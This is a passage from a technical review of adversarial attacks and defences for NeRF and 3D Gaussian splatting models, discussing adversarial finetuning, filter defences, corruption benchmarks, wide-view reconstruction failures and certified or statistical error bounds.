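|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fern" | 22.58 | 15.31 | 22.18 | 20.85 |
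| "Flower" | 24.93 | 15.90 | 22.75 | 19.58 |
| "Fortress" | 29.08 | 14.62 | 28.14 | 25.01 |
| "Horns" | 25.02 | 14.62 | 24.64 | 22.71 |

The attack lowers PSNR by an average of 2.4 dB after adversarial pretraining, compared with 10.3 dB before. The pretraining also lowers PSNR on clean photographs by about 0.40 to 2.18 dB. The result is fairly convincing because the model had not trained on these scenes and the test attack was much stronger than the one-step attack used in training.

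The second test concerned finetuning on the scene that the user wants to render. Ordinary finetuning raised IBRNet's average clean score from 23.73 to 26.05 dB but lowered its attacked score from 13.30 to 12.56 dB. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the scene. Adversarial finetuning removed almost all of the damage, as these averages over eight scenes show:

| Model | Finetuning | Clean photographs | Attacked photographs |
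|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet | Ordinary | 26.05 dB | 12.56 dB |
| IBRNet | Adversarial | 25.73 dB | 25.39 dB |
| GNT | Ordinary | 27.35 dB | 12.40 dB |
| GNT | Adversarial | 27.75 dB | 26.93 dB |

In Fu and colleagues' table, adversarial finetuning improved GNT's clean score on seven scenes but lowered it from 33.56 to 32.73 dB on "room", although they write that it improved the score on every scene.

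### Reasons to doubt the recovery

After adversarial finetuning, the attack lowers IBRNet's PSNR by only 0.34 dB. Such a small drop would be remarkable for a classifier, since even the best adversarially trained classifiers are clearly less accurate under attack than on clean images.

The finetuned model may score highly under attack because it has memorised the scene. It trained on clean photographs of the same place, so its weights may hold much of the geometry, and it may depend less on the source views. Giving it blank or scrambled source views would be a simple test. If the depth map stays roughly correct, the high score comes partly from memory and is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new scene.

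The need for clean photographs also limits the defence's use. Someone who has trustworthy photographs of a scene can render from those and discard the suspicious ones. If the photographs used for finetuning are also altered, the model learns from the altered scene. Fu and colleagues did not test this case.

The choice of test attack is another weakness. Fu and colleagues reused NeRFool with its original loss and settings, and they don't state whether they computed the perturbations on the hardened model or the original one. Researchers have broken many classifier defences that looked strong against existing attacks, often because the defence had only made the gradients less useful to the attacker. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, so there is no particular reason to think the robustness reported here is false. But a single attack is too little evidence to accept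 a near-complete recovery.

### What an adaptive test would need

An adaptive test of a hardened NeRF would include at least these steps:

- Compute the perturbations on the hardened model, from several random starting points, and continue until the loss stops rising.
- Increase the budget until the rendering collapses. With no budget at all, an attacker can replace every photograph with one of another place, so an attack that still does little damage is faulty.
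- Use losses that the training did not cover, such as errors in depth, errors across many viewpoints, or the distance to a chosen false image.
- Run an attack that only queries the model. If it does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.

The defences for 3DGS have not been tested this way either. Qiao and colleagues tested DefenseSplat, their wavelet filter, against the same "adaptive" objective that Li and colleagues used for RemedyGS. That objective doesn't include the filter, so the attack isn't optimised to bypass it.

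Even so, image quality barely recovered. On the synthetic "chair" scene, the filter reduced the number of Gaussians from 890,000 to 201,000, fewer than half the 440,000 that the clean scene needs. PSNR rose only from 30.14 to 30.31 dB, compared with 39.08 dB for the clean scene. Qiao and colleagues call the filter an effective defence, but it is effective only at limiting the computing load.

The same split appears when the ordinary Poison-splat attack gets stronger. These are averages for Tanks and Temples, without and with the full defence:

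| Budget | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 1.56 / 0.94 | 7,328 / 5,857 | 28.06 / 27.33 dB |
| 16/255 | 2.17 / 0.96 | 8,558 / 5,418 | 24.03 / 25.03 dB |
| 32/255 | 3.24 / 1.19 | 11,541 / 5,806 | 20.36 / 23.61 dB |
| 64/255 | 4.07 / 1.71 | 12,418 / 6,958 | 15.55 / 19.38 dB |

Memory stays below the clean level even at 64/255, but by then the picture is poor with or without the filter.

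An attacker who knows about the filter could probably do better by adding coarser roughness. With the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, removing the fine detail replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. This erases a checkerboard of single pixels alternating between +16 and −16 steps, but leaves a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares unchanged if the squares align with the blocks. The coarser checkerboard still has 60% of the total variation of the finer one. Whether it would create as many Gaussians is uncertain, because total variation is only a proxy for that number. The attacker could find out by maximizing the roughness of the filtered photographs instead of the originals.

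Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only one attack and its variant. They expect the filter to work on future attacks because perturbations mostly affect fine detail, but that is a property of the current attack that future attacks need not share.

### Fog, blur and noise

The evidence on accidental damage is broader. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrupted the photographs of the eight LLFF scenes with three kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at three strengths. They also built a version with eight synthetic objects, in which the fog thickens with distance and the focus blur depends on depth.

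They tested three per-scene methods (the original NeRF, Mip-NeRF and Plenoxels, which stores the scene in a grid without a neural network) and three generalizable ones (IBRNet, MVSNeRF and GPNR). The test photographs stayed clean. Some of the PSNR scores on the real scenes, averaged over the three strengths, are:

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
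| NeRF | 27.68 dB | 24.32 dB | 19.20 dB | 11.87 dB | 25.29 dB |
| Plenoxels | 27.45 dB | 20.72 dB | 19.20 dB | 12.44 dB | 24.78 dB |
| IBRNet | 25.71 dB | 21.88 dB | 19.39 dB | 13.74 dB | 23.91 dB |
| IBRNet, finetuned | 27.80 dB | 24.03 dB | 19.45 dB | 13.33 dB | 24.67 dB |
| GPNR | 24.58 dB | 21.56 dB | 19.13 dB | 12.83 dB | 23.34 dB |

Fog was by far the worst corruption, although Wang and colleagues point out that it is the easiest one for image classifiers. Much of this difference probably arises because the tasks differ. A classifier only has to recognise the object through the fog, whereas a NeRF that reconstructs the foggy scene perfectly will render the fog and score badly against a clear photograph. The fog results therefore show that these models don't remove fog, which they weren't designed to do.

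Finetuning on corrupted photographs sometimes made IBRNet worse. With defocus blur, its score fell from 20.54 to 19.67 dB. Wang and colleagues say strong corruption makes the views inconsistent, so the model learns false geometry. Plenoxels sometimes needed far more memory than usual because it filled empty space with density, so the kind of memory growth that Poison-splat causes deliberately can also happen by accident.

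### Why augmentation did not help

Classifiers often become more robust when they train on randomly altered images, but many of these alterations are unusable for a NeRF. Mixup and CutMix, for instance, combine two images, and the result no longer fits the camera positions. Wang and colleagues therefore chose AugMix, which changes each image more gently, and retrained the three generalizable models with it. None of the models improved, and IBRNet lost 0.35 dB on clean photographs and 0.13 dB on corrupted ones.

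They attribute this to the augmented photographs no longer matching any real 3D scene, which leaves the model without consistent views to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial pretraining also gives the model inconsistent photographs, and it made GNT much more robust to perturbations. A more likely explanation is that adversarial training uses the same kind of change as the test, while AugMix was supposed to help with corruptions the model had never seen.

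Changing IBRNet's feature encoder made little difference either. Its scores stayed between 20.76 and 20.97 dB across five designs that varied by a factor of 16 in the computation they required.

Cleaning the photographs first gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues used Restormer, a pretrained network that removes noise and blur. With Gaussian noise, it raised IBRNet's score from 21.88 to 23.23 dB. It handled shot noise badly, and the original NeRF's score fell from 23.74 to 20.49 dB. Any defence that cleans photographs before reconstruction therefore risks making the result worse than if they had been left alone.

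### Ten photographs around a building

Newer models can fail on clean photographs if the cameras are too far apart. In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested VGGT and two later models, Pi3X and VGGT-Ω, on two city scenes from Google Earth. Each model received ten images from an arc around a building, and the arc ranged from 30° to a full circle. A wider arc covered more of the building but left larger gaps between neighbouring cameras.

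The predicted surfaces were evaluated with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of predicted points that lie near the reference surface) and recall (the share of the reference surface that the prediction covers). A perfect score is 100%.

| Model | Scene | 30° | 90° | 180° | 360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | Toronto | 77.5% | 65.9% | 10.0% | 23.7% |
| Pi3X | Toronto | 85.6% | 52.9% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
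| VGGT-Ω | Toronto | 81.0% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 86.1% |
| VGGT | San Francisco | 54.4% | 61.1% | 19.6% | 9.4% |
| Pi3X | San Francisco | 74.6% | 81.5% | 26.3% | 15.3% |
| VGGT-Ω | San Francisco | 77.5% | 81.9% | 91.4% | 94.7% |

At wide angles, VGGT and Pi3X often produced several displaced copies of the same building. They failed to match widely separated views of the same object, even where parts of a façade still looked right.

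Part of VGGT-Ω's advantage comes from the test itself, because Li and colleagues made the reference surfaces by running VGGT-Ω on 70 images of each scene. But the duplicated buildings are visible in the pictures, so the other two models' failures are real. The study covers only two scenes, and it can't separate the effect of a larger camera rotation from that of less overlap between images.

The result also suggests an attack that alters no pixels. Someone who controls which photographs a model receives could remove the intermediate views and leave only widely spaced ones. This would work only if nobody looked at the output, because a duplicated skyscraper is easy to notice.

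### Why natural robustness is not enough

Tests with noise and blur measure what happens on average, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a rendered colour depends on n input values, and a small change δᵢ to value i moves the colour by gᵢδᵢ. If every gᵢ has the same size g and every input value moves up or down by s at random, most of the effects cancel and the colour typically moves by

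s · g · √n

An attacker who knows the gradient picks the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, and the colour moves by

s · g · n

With 10,000 relevant input values, the attacker's effect is 100 times larger, although both changes are equally faint. Real models aren't linear, so the advantage will differ in practice, but a model can easily withstand visible noise and still fail under a perturbation that nobody notices. IBRNet lost 3.8 dB to Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmark and 10.4 dB to NeRFool at 8/255. (The experiments used different settings, so the gap is only approximate.)

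A model trained to resist pixel changes of 8/255 has no particular protection against fog, which changes colours by far more. Likewise, VGGT-Ω's success with wide camera angles is not evidence that it resists pixel perturbations. Song and colleagues attacked the original VGGT, so the newer model would need its own test.

### Proving limits on a rendered colour

In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) present AbstractSplat, a program that computes limits on the pixel colours in renderings of finished Gaussian scenes. It takes a range of camera poses, or a range of values for the Gaussians' colours, positions and opacities, and returns a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. They prove that every rendering within the input range stays between these limits.

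The program replaces each step of the rendering calculation with linear functions that lie above and below the true result, and passes these limits on to the next step. Sorting the Gaussians by depth causes trouble. If it is uncertain which of two Gaussians is in front, a simple method has to allow for both orders and may count the same Gaussian twice. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by writing the transmittance as

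Tᵢ = Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ · [dⱼ < dᵢ])

where d is the distance to the camera and the bracket equals 1 if Gaussian j is in front of Gaussian i and 0 otherwise. This gives the same colour as sorting but tighter limits. In an example with three Gaussians, the upper limit for the red channel of one pixel was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with the new formula. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

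In full scenes the limits are much looser. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower limits, measured across the three colour channels together. The maximum gap, 1.73, means that the pixel could have any colour.

| Scene | Camera movement (scene units) | Image size | Time | Average gap, proven | Average gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 0.1 in every direction | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
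| "Garden" | 0.05 sideways | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| "Stump" | 0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For "garden", the gap between the proven limits is still nearly two thirds of its maximum, so the proof rules out very little. Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the limits but takes longer. Long, thin Gaussians loosen the limits, and Qiao and colleagues found that 3DGS tends to create such Gaussians to fit adversarial textures. A poisoned scene may therefore be harder to certify than a clean one.

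The guarantee covers only the final rendering step, not altered source photographs, structure-from-motion or the fitting of the scene. It could limit the damage from someone who changes the stored Gaussians by a known amount, or from a small error in the requested camera pose. If an attacker has already poisoned the scene, the program computes correct limits for the poisoned renderings.

In principle, such limits could help find objects planted at one viewpoint, because they cover every camera in a range and so can't miss a narrow region between samples, but for now they are probably too loose. The published method also gives each Gaussian a single colour for all directions, so it doesn't model the view-dependent colour that CLOAK uses.

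In a later version of the work, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) also use the limits to certify the output of a neural network that processes the images. Certifying a feed-forward model against altered photographs would first require a proof of how far the predicted Gaussians can move when the photographs change. The rendering limits could then be calculated from those ranges, but they would probably be very loose with more than 100,000 uncertain Gaussians.

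### Statistical limits

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantileGS*, offer a weaker kind of guarantee that is much easier to compute. For each pixel of a new view, their method gives an upper limit on the error that should hold 90% of the time. It leaves the 3DGS scene unchanged but adds two numbers to every Gaussian, which blend into an estimate of the median error, q₅₀, and of the error that 90% of cases stay below, q₉₀. The limit for pixel x is

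u(x) = q₉₀(x) + c · (q₉₀(x) − q₅₀(x))

The method chooses the constant c using held-out photographs, so that the limit holds for about 90% of their pixels. If the difference between the two estimates is very small, the method uses a fixed minimum instead. On LLFF, this correction raised the share of test pixels within the limit from 69.6% to 89.6%. On Mip-NeRF360, the share rose from 80.1% to 92.1%.

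The guarantee assumes that new pixels behave like those in the held-out photographs, and an attacker can break this assumption. A false object that appears only near one viewpoint will probably be absent from those photographs. If the attacker has also altered the held-out photographs, the method measures errors against a false scene.

The guarantee also holds only on average over pixels, and Xu and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to each view separately. Even if 90% of the pixels in a one-megapixel image were within their limits, the other 100,000 could form a 316 × 316 square, large enough for a planted object.

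### Feed-forward models

There appears to be no published defence against perturbed photographs for models that predict Gaussians or geometry in one pass. The attacks are recent, and Qiao and colleagues describe AdvSplat as the first systematic study of attacks on feed-forward Gaussian models. Finetuning removed the GhostSplat backdoor, but it addresses corrupted weights rather than perturbed photographs.

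Adversarial pretraining is the obvious defence to try. With one PGD step per update, as in the GNT test, training would take roughly twice as long. DefenseSplat's filter would need less computation, but it would probably work poorly against AdvSplat's evolutionary search for smooth perturbations, because a filter that removes fine detail would leave most of them in place.
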